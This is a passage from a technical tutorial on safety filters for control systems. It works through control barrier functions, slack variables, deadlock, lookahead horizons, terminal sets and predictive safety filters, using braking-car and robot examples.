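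next b = b − 0.1v − 0.06a.

At b = 0, the car must brake at v/0.6 or harder to keep b from becoming negative. At 10 m/s that is 16.7 m/s², but the brakes can deliver only 10 m/s². The filter therefore has no solution at 6 m and 10 m/s, although full braking would stop the car with half a metre to spare. The same formula also classifies the car as safe at 12 m and 20 m/s, when it needs 21 m to stop.

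A function can meet the usual definition of a control barrier function and still have this problem. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (Tan and Dimarogonas, 2021) states the definition this way: in every state, some control input must satisfy the condition, but that input can be as large as necessary. The function d − 0.6v meets the definition because hard enough braking always satisfies the condition. The designer has to repeat the check with the real input limits.

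Autenrieb and colleagues include command limits and assume that, in every state in the safe set, some command within those limits passes the filter. Their published settings do not quite support this assumption. A vehicle approaching an obstacle head-on at 3 m/s with 1.8 m of clearance is on the edge of the safe set. If it is moving along one of the horizontal axes, the condition requires a command of about 3.9 m/s² away from the obstacle, but the limit is 3.2 m/s². The guarantee therefore does not cover this state, although all their test runs finished safely.

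In the logs, this failure usually appears as corrections that grow until they reach the actuator's limit, after which the solver finds no solution. One remedy is to lengthen the time constant to 1 second, so that b = d − v. The car then never needs to brake harder than 10 m/s² at speeds up to 10 m/s, but at 10 m/s the filter keeps it at least 10 m away, when it needs only 5.5 m. The alternative is to keep the time constant at 0.6 seconds and limit the speed to 6 m/s.

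#### Two constraints that conflict

Two correct tests can also conflict, as in the earlier case of an obstacle ahead and a truck close behind. Suppose the car is 6 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, and a truck 3 m behind it, also moving at 10 m/s, immediately brakes at its maximum of 5 m/s². The car could avoid the obstacle by braking or stay ahead of the truck by coasting, but it can't do both. The truck needs 10.5 m to stop and has at most 9 m, the 3 m gap plus the car's 6 m to the obstacle, so one of the two collisions is certain.

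The filter does not detect this for the first eight steps, because some action still passes both of its tests. One test checks whether the car could still stop before the obstacle after the next step, and the other checks whether it could still stay ahead of the truck. After eight steps, the car is 0.45 m from the obstacle at 2.5 m/s, and the truck is 1.95 m behind it at 6 m/s. The obstacle test now requires braking at 10 m/s², but the truck test allows at most 7.5 m/s².

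An engineer can diagnose a conflict by solving the failed step again with each constraint removed in turn. If every reduced problem has a solution, each constraint can be satisfied on its own and the fault lies in combining them. The remedy is to compute one feasible set for both constraints, with the truck's position and speed as part of the state. At these speeds, that set would require the two gaps to add up to at least 10.5 m, so the filter would have to act before the truck came so close. Giving one constraint priority lets the filter return an action, but it only determines which collision happens. Tan and Dimarogonas listed the behaviour of filters with input limits and several compatible barriers as an open problem.

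### What slack variables do and hide

Engineers often prevent infeasibility by adding a *slack variable*, a number ε ≥ 0 by which the action may miss the requirement, and penalizing larger values of ε. The solver then always returns an action, but that action may be unsafe.

At 6 m and 10 m/s, the feasible-set filter requires a ≤ −5. Adding slack relaxes this to a ≤ −5 + ε. If the controller proposes no braking and the filter minimises a² + λε², the car brakes at 5λ/(1 + λ), which is always less than 5. With λ = 1 it brakes at 2.5 m/s², and with λ = 9 at 4.5 m/s². Even if the car brakes fully from then on, its stopping distance exceeds the distance left by 25 cm in the first case and 5 cm in the second. A safe action was available, but the filter chose weaker braking to stay closer to the proposal.

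A linear penalty avoids this. If the filter minimises a² + λε, it brakes at λ/2 until λ reaches 10, and at exactly 5 m/s² for any larger λ. Schoellig and colleagues state more generally that in convex problems, a large enough linear penalty reproduces the solution of the original problem whenever one exists. They recommend adding a quadratic term to discourage large violations when no solution exists.

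Penalizing slack does not help when the action cannot affect the test. If the distance test has slack and the car is 0 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, it needs 1 m of slack whatever action it takes. Because the penalty is the same for every action, the filter picks the one closest to the proposed action, which is the proposed action itself. The car hits the obstacle without braking, although the solver returns a success status. Without slack, the solve would have failed, which could have triggered full braking.

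The system therefore needs to log the slack at every step, and any value above the solver's numerical tolerance should count as a failed safety test. It also helps to plan a response, usually a backup policy such as full braking.

A designer can sometimes compensate for slack by enlarging the safety margin. In *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026) prove an upper bound on the slack in their controller and enlarge the margin to allow for it. They also find that part of the slack comes from the robots' limited deceleration, and that increasing the penalty cannot remove this part. The car with b = d − 0.6v has the same problem. From 6 m and 10 m/s, full braking takes b to −0.4 at the next step and to −1.0 at its lowest. If the car begins full braking 1 m earlier, b never becomes negative. But 1 m is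 enough only up to a certain speed, so the designer needs a bound that covers every speed the car can reach.

### When the system stays safe but stops

Slack does less harm on a requirement unrelated to safety. Many filters also require progress towards a goal, measured by a *control Lyapunov function* that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. The filter enforces the barrier condition strictly and allows slack only in the requirement that the Lyapunov function decrease. As long as the barrier is valid, this always leaves a safe action, but that action may be to stand still. A system is in *deadlock* when it stays safe but stops making progress because of the filter.

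Suppose a robot can set its velocity directly. It is at (−1, 0), touching a round obstacle of radius 1 m centred at the origin. Its goal is at (3, 0), and the controller proposes the velocity (4, 0), towards the goal. With b = x² + y² − 1, the barrier condition rules out any motion to the right, so the filter chooses the closest permitted velocity, (0, 0). A sideways velocity such as (0, 2) is also safe and would take the robot around the obstacle, but it differs from the proposal by 4.47 m/s, compared with 4 m/s for standing still. Because the robot does not move, the filter chooses (0, 0) again at every later step.

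A deadlocked system is not doomed. The robot can stand at (−1, 0) forever without violating the constraint, so its state is in the feasible set, and a planner or human operator has time to find a way out. Stricter safety limits would be the wrong response, because the robot is already safe. Standing still can eventually become dangerous if the constraint covers more than collisions. For example, if the battery must never run out, the robot's state is still feasible as long as some policy could take it to a charger in time, but the policy that leaves it standing there is unsafe.

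#### Which stopping points attract the robot

A robot is unlikely to arrive at exactly (−1, 0), so the danger depends on whether it also gets stuck when it arrives nearby. The filter removes the part of the proposed velocity that points into the obstacle, and the robot slides along the edge, away from the stopping point, at 3 sin θ m/s, where θ is its angle around the obstacle from that point. A robot that starts 1 cm to one side gets clear of the obstacle in about 1.9 seconds.

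Suppose the controller corrects sideways errors six times as strongly as forward ones, so it proposes (3 − x, −6y). The sliding speed becomes sin θ (3 − 5 cos θ), which is negative for angles below 53°. Any robot on the edge within 53° of the stopping point now slides back to it, so small disturbances no longer free the robot.

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) show in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* that a stopping point on an obstacle's edge attracts nearby robots if the contour of the Lyapunov function through that point curves more sharply than the obstacle does. In the example, this happens once the sideways correction is more than four times as strong as the forward one. Their simulation also used a ratio of six to one, and a robot that started well away from the obstacle still got stuck on its edge.

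Tan and Dimarogonas work out where all such stopping points can be. On the edge of the safe set, the robot stops because the barrier condition is active. Inside the set, it stops because the filter allows slack in the requirement to make progress. In one of their examples, the robot drifts away from its goal faster the further away it is. It can come to rest as far as √(2/p) from the goal, where p is the penalty on that slack, so a hundredfold increase in p cuts this distance to a tenth. A higher penalty does not always get the robot to its goal, though. In another example, it stopped on the edge of the safe set with p = 0.1 and inside the set with p = 1 or 10.

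#### Remedies and their limits

Tan and Dimarogonas's modified filter starts with a controller that would reach the goal if there were no obstacle, and changes that controller's action as little as possible. They prove that this removes every unwanted stopping point inside the safe set. It also removes those on the set's edge where the control input has no immediate effect on the barrier, but not the one behind a round obstacle.

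No smooth rule from positions to velocities can take the robot to the goal from every starting point around such an obstacle. Robots that start far to either side pass the obstacle on that side, so from at least one starting point in between, the robot must pass on neither side. The set of starting points that fail can be small, however. With equal forward and sideways corrections, only robots exactly on the line behind the obstacle get stuck, whereas the six-to-one controller traps robots throughout a whole region. A controller that stores its choice of side, or a barrier that changes over time, might avoid the problem, but Tan and Dimarogonas leave such designs to future work.

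Reis and colleagues instead rotate the Lyapunov function as the robot approaches the obstacle, so that the direction towards lower values no longer points straight into it. A third constraint in the filter enforces the rotation. In their simulations, all the robots reached the goal from the same starting points as before. The method needs a Lyapunov function whose contours are not circles, since rotating a circle changes nothing, and the proof assumes a convex barrier function and full control over every direction of motion. Tan and Dimarogonas point out that Reis and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that the filter with the extra constraint has a solution, so preventing deadlock this way may make the filter infeasible again.

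#### Several robots

Robots can also block one another. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, study robots that each run a minimal-change filter and share responsibility for avoiding collisions equally. They define a robot as deadlocked if its filter outputs zero velocity when the proposed velocity is nonzero. Both velocities are easy to log, but a monitor needs a small threshold and a minimum duration because in practice the output approaches zero gradually. The monitor would miss a robot that moves back and forth without making progress. Grover and colleagues did not analyse that case because it never occurred in their simulations.

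Two robots provably always deadlock if they face each other on a line and each has its goal beyond the other. Both move freely at first, but then the collision constraint begins to slow one robot, and later the other, as the gap shrinks towards the required safety distance. Making one robot more aggressive does not prevent the deadlock, because neither controller commands sideways movement and neither filter adds any. Three identical robots on the corners of an equilateral triangle also deadlock if each has to reach the point directly opposite. The analysis leaves out speed limits.

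In every deadlock, the pull towards a robot's goal exactly balances the push from other robots, and only those at the safety distance push. At least one other robot must be at exactly that distance, and none can be closer, so the stopped robots are safe. *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2019), an earlier version of the work, reports that the analysis gets harder roughly exponentially with the number of robots. A designer therefore cannot expect to list all the deadlocks of a large fleet in advance.

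Many systems add a small random movement to free deadlocked robots. This often works, but Grover and colleagues note that it does not guarantee the deadlock won't return. With the six-to-one controller, for example, a push that moves the robot less than 53° around the obstacle does not free it. Grover's team uses the geometry of the deadlock to design a controller that provably resolves it. They demonstrated the controller with two and three robots, in simulation and on hardware.

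More recent designs try to avoid unnecessary manoeuvres or prevent deadlock. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) uses an indicator function to decide when a group of robots needs deadlock resolution. Rostomyan and colleagues use a matrix that specifies how much each robot yields to each of the others, and they derive conditions on the matrix and the original controller that rule out deadlock. The matrix lets the designer express preferences about which robots give way without imposing a strict order of priority. A team that changes the controller has to check the conditions again to keep the guarantee.

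### When small corrections add up to large ones

A filter with a valid barrier can keep a system safe and moving but still interfere more than necessary, because making the smallest correction now may require much larger corrections later.

The car is an example of this if interventions are measured by the sum of the squared differences between the proposed and applied accelerations. Starting 8 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, the feasible-set filter does nothing for two steps, then brakes at 5 m/s² once, at 10 m/s² nine times and at 5 m/s² once more, for a total of 950. Braking at a constant 6.67 m/s² from the beginning also stops the car exactly at the obstacle, in 15 steps and with a total of 667, about 30 per cent less. The filter cannot find this solution because it makes the smallest change that passes its test, and coasting passes at 8 m, so it makes no correction there.

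This failure shows up in the logs as a long period without corrections, then a series of large ones near the edge of the safe set. A filter can avoid this by planning several steps ahead, which takes more computation. Autenrieb and colleagues instead train a neural network to estimate the future cost.

Their network W(x) approximates the lowest total cost of all future corrections from state x among policies that always satisfy the barrier condition. If the estimate were exact, the quantity

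W(next x) − W(x) + cost of the current correction

would be zero for the best action and positive for any action that makes the total cost higher. The filter penalises positive values of this quantity and keeps its usual preference for small immediate corrections. It may therefore change an action that already passes the safety test. The cost requirement has slack and the barrier condition has none, so an inaccurate network can make the filter wasteful but cannot make it accept an action that fails the barrier condition.

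Autenrieb and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly past two spherical obstacles. They trained the network with data from 800 starting points and compared the filters on 100 new ones, over 90 steps each:

| Filter | Mean total cost of corrections | Mean computing time per step (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal change, one step | 200.5 | 0.31 |
| Learned future cost | 101.3 | 3.31 |
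| Planning 15 steps ahead | 83.8 | 24.97 |

The learned filter reduced the mean cost by 49.5 per cent and beat the minimal-change filter from all 100 starting points. Two more networks, trained from different random initial values, reduced it by 50.6 and 49.2 per cent. In one run that the paper describes in detail, the learned filter corrected the first command, which the minimal-change filter left unchanged. Its total cost for that run was 93.6, compared with 218.0 for the minimal-change filter and 74.4 for the best trajectory found offline. The smallest clearance rose from 6 cm to 22 cm.

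The new starting points were in the same environment as the training data, with the same two obstacles, so the result is only weak evidence of how the network would perform elsewhere. The network estimates the cost of correcting one fixed controller. If that controller is a policy still learning, the estimate becomes outdated as the policy changes. The theory doesn't guarantee a saving in every run, although the log of a completed run is sometimes enough to prove that there was one.

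All the filters in the comparison completed every run safely, so the experiment measured the cost of intervention, not any gain in safety. Autenrieb and colleagues prove that their filter has a solution in exactly the same states as the minimal-change filter with the same barrier. If the barrier ignores the limits of the brakes, both filters run out of actions in the same states. The learned filter may happen to avoid those states because it acts earlier, but its design does not ensure this. Its training target assumes that a policy can satisfy the barrier condition forever at a finite cost. No such cost exists from a state where every policy eventually runs out of permitted actions, so the filter cannot learn it.

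## Choosing how far ahead to look

A filter that checks only the next step may not reject an action until the violation is one step away. Checking more steps gives an earlier warning but takes more computation, so the designer must choose the *lookahead horizon*, the number of future steps a safety check examines. In its simplest form, an n-step check passes a state if the system satisfies the constraint now and some sequence of n available actions would keep it satisfied for the next n steps. It passes an action if the action can begin such a sequence.

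### Passing now and passing for ever

Yang and colleagues call a state *initially feasible* under a given check if some policy passes the check from that state. They call it *endlessly feasible* if every later state is also initially feasible, whichever passing actions the controller chooses. The states with each property form the initially feasible region and the endlessly feasible region.

Suppose the car is 8 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, and the controller brakes as little as a five-step check permits. It coasts to 7, 6, 5 and 4 m, because each time a plan that begins with coasting avoids the obstacle for five steps. At 4 m only full braking passes the check, and even that takes the car out of the set left by five rounds of the backward recursion. At the next step no action passes, and the car hits the obstacle. The starting state was therefore feasible but not endlessly feasible under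 this check. Starting a kilometre away would not help, because the controller could coast until it was just as close, so no state at 10 m/s is endlessly feasible under a five-step check.

For any check weaker than the full requirement to satisfy the constraint for ever, the feasible set lies between the two regions. Yang and colleagues prove that strengthening such a check brings both regions closer to it:

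endlessly feasible (weaker check) ⊆ endlessly feasible (stronger check) ⊆ feasible set ⊆ initially feasible (stronger check) ⊆ initially feasible (weaker check).

The initially feasible region shrinks because fewer states have a plan that passes. But the endlessly feasible region grows because fewer actions pass in each state, so the controller has fewer chances to choose one that leads to failure later.

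The result does not extend to checks stricter than the full requirement. Suppose a designer requires the next state to be feasible, which makes every feasible state endlessly feasible. The designer then adds a margin by also requiring the next distance to be at least 20 m. A car at 10 m/s can now coast until it is 20 m from the obstacle, where no action passes the check. Only parked cars are still endlessly feasible. The designer can get a margin that works by moving the obstacle 20 m closer in the constraint itself and recomputing the feasible set.

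### The braking experiment

Yang and colleagues tested several horizons on the braking car. Their model predictive controller minimised the sum of squared accelerations over ten steps and kept the distance nonnegative for the first n. They mapped the regions by running the controller from every state in the plotted range.

With short horizons, some runs that started in feasible states crashed, and the controller also found solutions in states from which failure was already certain. According to the tutorial, a two-step horizon is too weak. At 10 m/s, a two-step check accepts the car at a distance of 1.9 m, less than half what it needs to stop. As the horizon grew, the region where the controller found a first solution shrank, and the region where it kept finding solutions grew. At ten steps, both nearly matched the feasible set. A simulated unicycle steering around a round obstacle showed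 the same pattern.

The experiment tested whether one controller kept finding solutions, which is easier to achieve than staying feasible forever under every action that passes the check. For example, at 6.4 m and 10 m/s, a ten-step check still allows the car to coast, because a plan that coasts for one step and then brakes fully reaches the obstacle only at the tenth step, still moving at 1 m/s. But coasting takes the car to 5.4 m, where it can no longer avoid a crash. The controller in the experiment would brake fully at 6.4 m instead, because it minimises squared accelerations and early braking reduces the distance covered more than late braking does. A different objective with the same horizon could cause a crash.

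Yang and colleagues also compared predicted and actual paths in a run with a five-step horizon. The predictions made at the second and third steps differed from the car's actual path because each new plan included constraints that the previous one had not covered. From the fourth step the paths agreed, but only because the car was already braking as hard as it could, too late to avoid a collision. Engineers can check logged predictions for this pattern. If the model is accurate but the plans keep changing as the system nears a constraint, the horizon may be too short.

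### How many steps are enough

Full braking takes 1 m/s off the car's speed at each step, so a car at 10 m/s stops after ten steps. If any plan keeps the distance nonnegative for those ten steps, full braking does too, and afterwards the car is parked and safe for ever. A state that passes the check is therefore feasible. The sufficient horizon is

top speed ÷ speed lost per step,

rounded up to a whole number. This gives 10 steps at 10 m/s and 30 steps at 30 m/s. A ten-step check at 30 m/s would pass the car from 25.5 m, although it needs 46.5 m to stop.

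The formula counts steps from the state being tested. A filter that evaluates actions should test the state each action leads to, so at 10 m/s it looks eleven steps ahead of the current state. An eleven-step check rejects coasting at 6.4 m.

The physically important quantity is the duration of the lookahead. The car needs one second to stop from 10 m/s, which is 10 steps of 0.1 s but 100 steps of 0.01 s. If a wet road halves the braking deceleration, the stopping time and the number of steps both double.

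Checking one particular policy can also require a longer horizon than checking whether any safe plan exists. Suppose an engineer simulates constant half braking from 8 m and 10 m/s for ten steps. The car is then 25 cm from the obstacle and has not violated the constraint, but it is still moving at 5 m/s and hits the obstacle at the next step. Yang and colleagues found the same kind of error in a barely trained policy, which passed its ten-step check in some states but crashed later.

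A short horizon is enough for the car because it can stop. A vehicle that moves forward one cell per step and can neither stop nor reverse may need a longer one. Suppose it reaches a fork where it can enter either a loop, which it can circle forever, or a dead-end corridor of 25 cells. A ten-step check allows it to enter the corridor, because 24 moves remain after the first cell. The check first fails in the sixteenth cell, where nine moves remain, but the vehicle was certain to fail once it entered the corridor. A longer horizon would keep it out of this corridor, but not out of one with more cells than the horizon has steps, so no fixed horizon is enough for every layout.

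For a system with M allowed states, looking M steps ahead is always enough. A plan of M steps makes M + 1 visits to allowed states, counting the start, so it visits at least one state twice, and the system can repeat the loop between those visits forever. This bound is usually too large to be useful. On a grid of 10,000 cells it gives 10,000 steps, even if ten would be enough.

If a system has infinitely many states, there may be no finite horizon long enough to detect every state that is certain to fail. There is none for the balanced stick, because its backward recursion never finishes, but a ten-step check still overstates the largest safe lean by only 0.3 per cent. In the corridor, however, extra steps do not help until the horizon reaches the corridor's full length. Before relying on a plain lookahead check, the designer needs to know how long a system that is certain to fail can continue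 without a violation.

### Requiring the plan to end somewhere safe

A *terminal set* makes that knowledge unnecessary. It is a known controlled invariant set in which every checked plan must end. The standard proof that this gives persistent feasibility works by shifting the old plan one step forward:

1. At the current state x₀, the controller has a plan of N actions that leads through allowed states x₁, x₂ and so on to x_N, which is in the terminal set.
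2. It applies the first action, and the system moves to x₁ as predicted.
3. The remaining N − 1 actions still lead from x₁ through allowed states to x_N.
4. Because the terminal set is controlled invariant, some action leads from x_N to another state in the set. Adding this action to the end gives a new plan of N actions that passes the check.

The check therefore has a solution at x₁ and, by the same argument, at every later step. The shifted plan only has to exist. The controller does not have to follow it, and the original plan does not have to be optimal. With a terminal set, every initially feasible state is endlessly feasible.

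The proof requires an accurate prediction of the next state, a controlled invariant terminal set, and constraints that do not change between steps.

The obvious terminal set for the car is standstill. With five steps, the controller can then certify the car only up to 5 m/s, because full braking cannot stop it from a higher speed in time. It rejects the car at 6 m/s even if the obstacle is 500 m away. A larger terminal set helps. For example, a plan could end in any state from which constant half braking would stop the car before the obstacle. The table gives the smallest distance, in metres, from which a five-step check passes the car:

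| Speed (m/s) | Distance actually needed | No terminal set | Must end at standstill | Must end where half braking is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.0 | never passes | 6.75 |
| 20 | 21.0 | 9.0 | never passes | 32.25 |
| 30 | 46.5 | 14.0 | never passes | 77.75 |

A short horizon causes false-safe errors when the check has no terminal set and false-doomed errors when it has one. The first kind of check corresponds to the outside-in recursion and the second to the inside-out recursion, with one round for each step of lookahead. At low speeds all the rules give the same result, because the car can stop within the horizon.

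A designer can also make the terminal condition less restrictive without lengthening the plan. In *On generalized terminal state constraints for model predictive control*, Fagiano and Teel (2012) let the plan end at any steady state (a state where the system can remain) instead of one fixed in advance. The car's plan could then end with it stopped anywhere before the obstacle, rather than at a marked spot. They show that this method generally accepts more starting states than existing approaches with the same amount of computation.

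Where no suitable set is available, a neural network can approximate one. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) trains networks on precomputed safety values and uses their output as a terminal constraint or as a barrier in a safety filter. In simulations and on real robots, these methods avoided collisions better than geometric and hand-designed ones, particularly with moving obstacles and with short horizons, where the terminal condition matters most. The design ensures that the predicted safe set never overlaps an obstacle given to the network, however inaccurate the network is. The set could still include states farther from the obstacle where a later collision is unavoidable, so the shift argument does not guarantee persistent feasibility.

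### A predictive safety filter, step by step

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, use a terminal set to protect a system from an untrusted learner. Their *predictive safety filter* looks for a complete plan instead of testing only the next state. At each time step it does the following:

1. It receives the current state and the learner's proposed action.
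2. It searches for N actions, the first as close as possible to the proposal. The plan must satisfy the state and action limits, stay where the model is accurate, and end in the terminal set.
3. If it finds such a plan, it applies the first action. The rest of the plan becomes the backup.
4. If it finds none, it repeats the search with a shorter horizon, equal to the number of actions left in the backup plan. The backup itself solves this shorter problem, so a solution exists. The filter applies the first action of the solution.
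5. If the backup has run out, the system is in the terminal set, and a terminal policy takes over.

The fourth step is needed because the shift argument guarantees a new full-length plan only if the terminal set is invariant, and Wabersich and Zeilinger do not require that. They require only a known policy that satisfies the constraints forever from any state in the set, even if the system leaves the set.

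For example, the terminal set might contain states in which the car is at least 1 m from the obstacle and moving at 3 m/s or less, with full braking as the terminal policy. The car is at 1.9 m and 5 m/s, the horizon is two steps, and the learner always proposes coasting. Only braking fully twice brings the car into the terminal set, taking it to 1.4 m at 4 m/s and then to 1 m at 3 m/s. After the first step, no new two-step plan ends in the terminal set, because even full braking would bring the car to 0.7 m. The filter therefore uses the one action left in the backup plan, and the terminal policy then stops the car 0.4 m from the obstacle. The car has left the terminal set but never violated the constraint. Since the car cannot reverse, it cannot return to the terminal set, so the filter never finds another full plan and the learner does not regain control.

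A stored plan is useful even with an invariant terminal set, because a solver can fail to find a solution that exists. Asadi and Sharma (2026), in *Safety-Aware Dimension Selection for Reduced-Order Model Predictive Control*, point out that a local nonlinear solver cannot prove that a problem has no solution. Their controller verifies each plan separately before accepting it, and follows the last verified plan if the solver returns no usable plan. They prove that the controller can follow that stored plan for up to N steps, after which the system is in the terminal set. The proof assumes a plant without disturbances or model error.

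#### When the model is inexact

A longer plan gives the controller more time to reach the terminal set, but it also gives prediction errors more time to grow. Asadi and Sharma save computation by predicting a system of 160 state variables with a smaller model, and they bound the resulting error at every step. In their example, the bound grows by a factor of up to 1.215 per step, not counting new error. An error at the first predicted step can be 2.6 times as large by the sixth and 40 times as large by the twentieth. A plan passes the check only if every state within the error bound is safe and every possible final state is in the terminal set, so a longer horizon may make the check harder to pass. In simulation, their controller switched to a more detailed model, with up to 32 variables, when the system came close to its safety limit. A controller using the small model without error bounds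 repeatedly crossed the limit.

Wabersich and Zeilinger handle an uncertain model by predicting an average path and tightening the constraints around it, so that the true path satisfies the original constraints with a chosen probability. This probability can cover all future time because the uncertainty is about fixed parameters of the system, not new random noise at every step.

Even a small departure from the model's assumptions can leave the filter without a solution. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second planning problem with softened constraints, which always has a solution and steers the system back to states where the original filter works. Suppose the five-step filter with a standstill requirement controls a car at 5 m/s, and a gust of wind pushes it to 5.2 m/s. The filter can no longer find a plan that stops the car within five steps,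 even if the obstacle is 50 m away, but gentle braking soon makes one possible again. No recovery method can help if the disturbance has made failure unavoidable.

### When a controller can do without a terminal set

Terminal sets are often difficult to compute, and many engineers leave them out. *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (Perez, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) reviews and extends the conditions under which theory supports this. The controller must be steering the system towards a resting point, with a cost function that is zero there and increases with distance from it. The controller must also be able to reach that point at a limited total cost, and the horizon must be long enough.

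Under these conditions, the objective can replace an explicit terminal set. Suppose the best plan from the current state has an objective value of at most B, however long the horizon, and every step outside a neighbourhood of the resting point adds at least c. If the horizon is longer than B/c steps, the best plan must enter the neighbourhood, because staying outside would push the total above B. If the controller can keep the system there, the neighbourhood serves as a terminal set without being imposed as a constraint.

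The horizon this argument requires can be much longer than the system needs. For the car, let the cost of each step be the square of the speed. Full braking from 10 m/s has a total cost of 100 + 81 + … + 1 = 385. Each step at 1 m/s or more adds at least 1, so the argument guarantees that the plan slows the car below 1 m/s only if the horizon is longer than 385 steps, although ten steps are enough to stop it.

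According to Perez and colleagues, earlier results required the allowed set to be controlled invariant, either everywhere, which is very hard to ensure, or at least near the resting point. Boccia, Grüne and Worthmann removed even the local condition in 2014, but their method typically requires very long horizons.

Perez and colleagues instead add a second stretch of M steps to a plan of N steps, and multiply the cost of the second stretch by a weight λ. They assume that in a region near the resting point, where the M-step cost is at most some number β, a controller planning M steps ahead reduces its remaining cost at every step by at least a fixed fraction of the current step's cost. They prove that if the optimal plan is not in this region after its first N steps, it stays outside throughout those steps. Such a plan costs more than Nc + λβ, where c is now the smallest cost of a step outside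 the region, so from any state with a lower optimal cost, the optimal plan must reach the region. The controller is persistently feasible from these states, provided λ is at least the inverse of the fixed fraction.

The result also shows why a larger weight helps. Suppose some plan costs C over its first N steps and ends where the remaining M-step cost is m, with m below β. The total is C + λm, which meets the bound if

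λ ≥ (C − Nc)/(β − m).

A large enough weight therefore certifies any state from which the controller can reach the inside of the region within N steps. If the controller can only just reach the region's edge, the weight must be very large.

This theory covers controllers whose objective is to bring the system to rest, so it does not apply to the car that minimises braking effort. Coasting adds nothing to that car's objective at any speed, so minimising the objective does not make the car slow down before the constraint requires it. A minimal-change safety filter has the same problem, because its objective is zero whenever it accepts the learner's action. A filter that follows an arbitrary learner needs a terminal set or a proven bound on how long the system can avoid a violation after entering a doomed state.

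### From a number of steps to a penalty

Such a bound is also useful when the designer enforces safety through the reward. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, penalise violations during training. The designer specifies which states are violations but does not have to know which are doomed. They assume there is a number H* such that any sequence of H* actions from a doomed state leads to a violation.

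Under this assumption, an H*-step check detects every doomed state. The assumption holds for the car at speeds up to 10 m/s with H* = 10, and for the 25-cell corridor with H* = 25. It fails for the stick, because a lean just above the limit can take arbitrarily long to cause a violation.

The assumption also makes it possible to calculate how large the penalty must be. Suppose that ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, that each step counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1, and that a violation costs C at that step and every step afterwards. An action that leads to a doomed state can earn at most r_max for H = H* + 1 steps, counting its own step, and −C from then on. Its total is at most

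[(1 − γᴴ) r_max − γᴴC] / (1 − γ).

A policy that stays safe earns at least r_min/(1 − γ). The safe choice therefore always has the higher total if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

The required penalty grows exponentially with H, because the learner discounts a violation more heavily the later it comes. For rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty per step must exceed these values:

| Longest time from a doomed state to a violation | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 |
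|---|---|---|
| 10 steps (the car at up to 10 m/s) | 0.12 | 2.2 |
| 30 steps (the car at up to 30 m/s) | 0.37 | 25 |
| 100 steps | 1.8 | 42,000 |

If the designer sets the penalty for 10 m/s and the car later drives at 30 m/s, the optimal policy may crash. Discounting also, in effect, imposes an implicit horizon. Even a sufficient penalty guarantees only that the exact optimum is safe. A learned estimate can still rank a fatal action above a safe one if its error is larger than the difference between their totals, and that difference can be very small when the penalty is just above the bound.

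### Obstacles the sensors have not detected

Even a correct model and a valid terminal set don't guarantee persistent feasibility if the constraints change as the robot sees more of its surroundings. Suppose the car is moving at 10 m/s and its sensor detects obstacles only within 5 m. While the road appears empty, every plan looks safe. When an obstacle appears 5 m ahead, the car already cannot avoid hitting it. The shift argument fails because the old plan was safe only under the constraints known when it was made.

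At this speed the sensor needs a range of at least 6.5 m, the stopping distance plus the metre the car may travel between two readings. If the range cannot be increased, the controller can treat everything beyond it as an obstacle. The car must then always be able to stop within the 5 m it can see, which limits the speed it can hold to at most 8.6 m/s. As long as the obstacles do not move and the sensor misses nothing within its range, new readings can only add to the free space, so the old plan stays valid and the shift argument works again.

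Moving obstacles can occupy space that was free. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) therefore conclude in *Policy Library CBF* that passing a check on the current sensor data does not guarantee that a later check will have a solution. They prove persistent feasibility only when the dynamics and constraints are fixed and the backup policies meet further conditions. In a changing environment, their filter certifies safety only for a finite horizon and repeats the calculation as new data arrive.

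The filter simulates a library of fallback policies in parallel and keeps those that satisfy the current constraints over the horizon. It selects the policy that leaves the widest range of actions, then uses the action in that range closest to the proposed one. If no policy satisfies the constraints, the filter applies the one with the largest predicted safety margin, but safety is not guaranteed.

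Kim and colleagues tested the filter in 100 simulated runs of a robot in a hospital. Each run had 50 moving people, and two or three stretchers that filled the width of a narrow corridor. The robot could detect moving obstacles up to 24 m away if nothing blocked its view, and the filter simulated each policy for 7.2 seconds. Stopping in the corridor was unsafe because the robot would be in the stretchers' path. The robot could not outrun the stretchers either, since they moved at 3 m/s and its top speed was 2.85 m/s. But once the robot is retreating at full speed, the gap shrinks by only about 1.1 m in 7.2 seconds. A finite-horizon check can therefore approve a retreat in which the stretchers catch the robot after the horizon ends, much as it approves a corridor longer than its horizon.

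The robot had to enter a side room and wait. When the filter's library included policies for entering nearby rooms, the robot reached its goal in 86 runs, collided or had no permitted action in 12, and ran out of time in 2. The best method with a single fallback succeeded in 14 runs. Much of this difference reflects the choice of fallback, which was to retrace the route and could not work for long because the stretchers were faster. A larger library was not enough by itself, since a version that used the same policies but selected the one requiring the smallest immediate correction succeeded only once.

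## Learning to recognise doomed states

Lookahead needs a model the controller can run forward, and a lasting guarantee usually needs a terminal set as well. For a humanoid robot or a hospital patient, engineers may have neither, and the system has far too many state variables for a grid. But they often have records of what followed each action, which a neural network can use to estimate the *safety value*, the worst constraint value the system will meet when starting from a given state and following the safest policy.

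### The value of a state and of an action

As before, h(x) is positive when the state x violates the constraint, so h = −d for the car. The state x is feasible if its safety value V(x) is zero or below.

The largest constraint value from now on is either the present one or the largest from the next step on. No action can change the present one, so the safest policy minimises the other. This gives

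V(x) = max{ h(x), min over u of V(next x) }.

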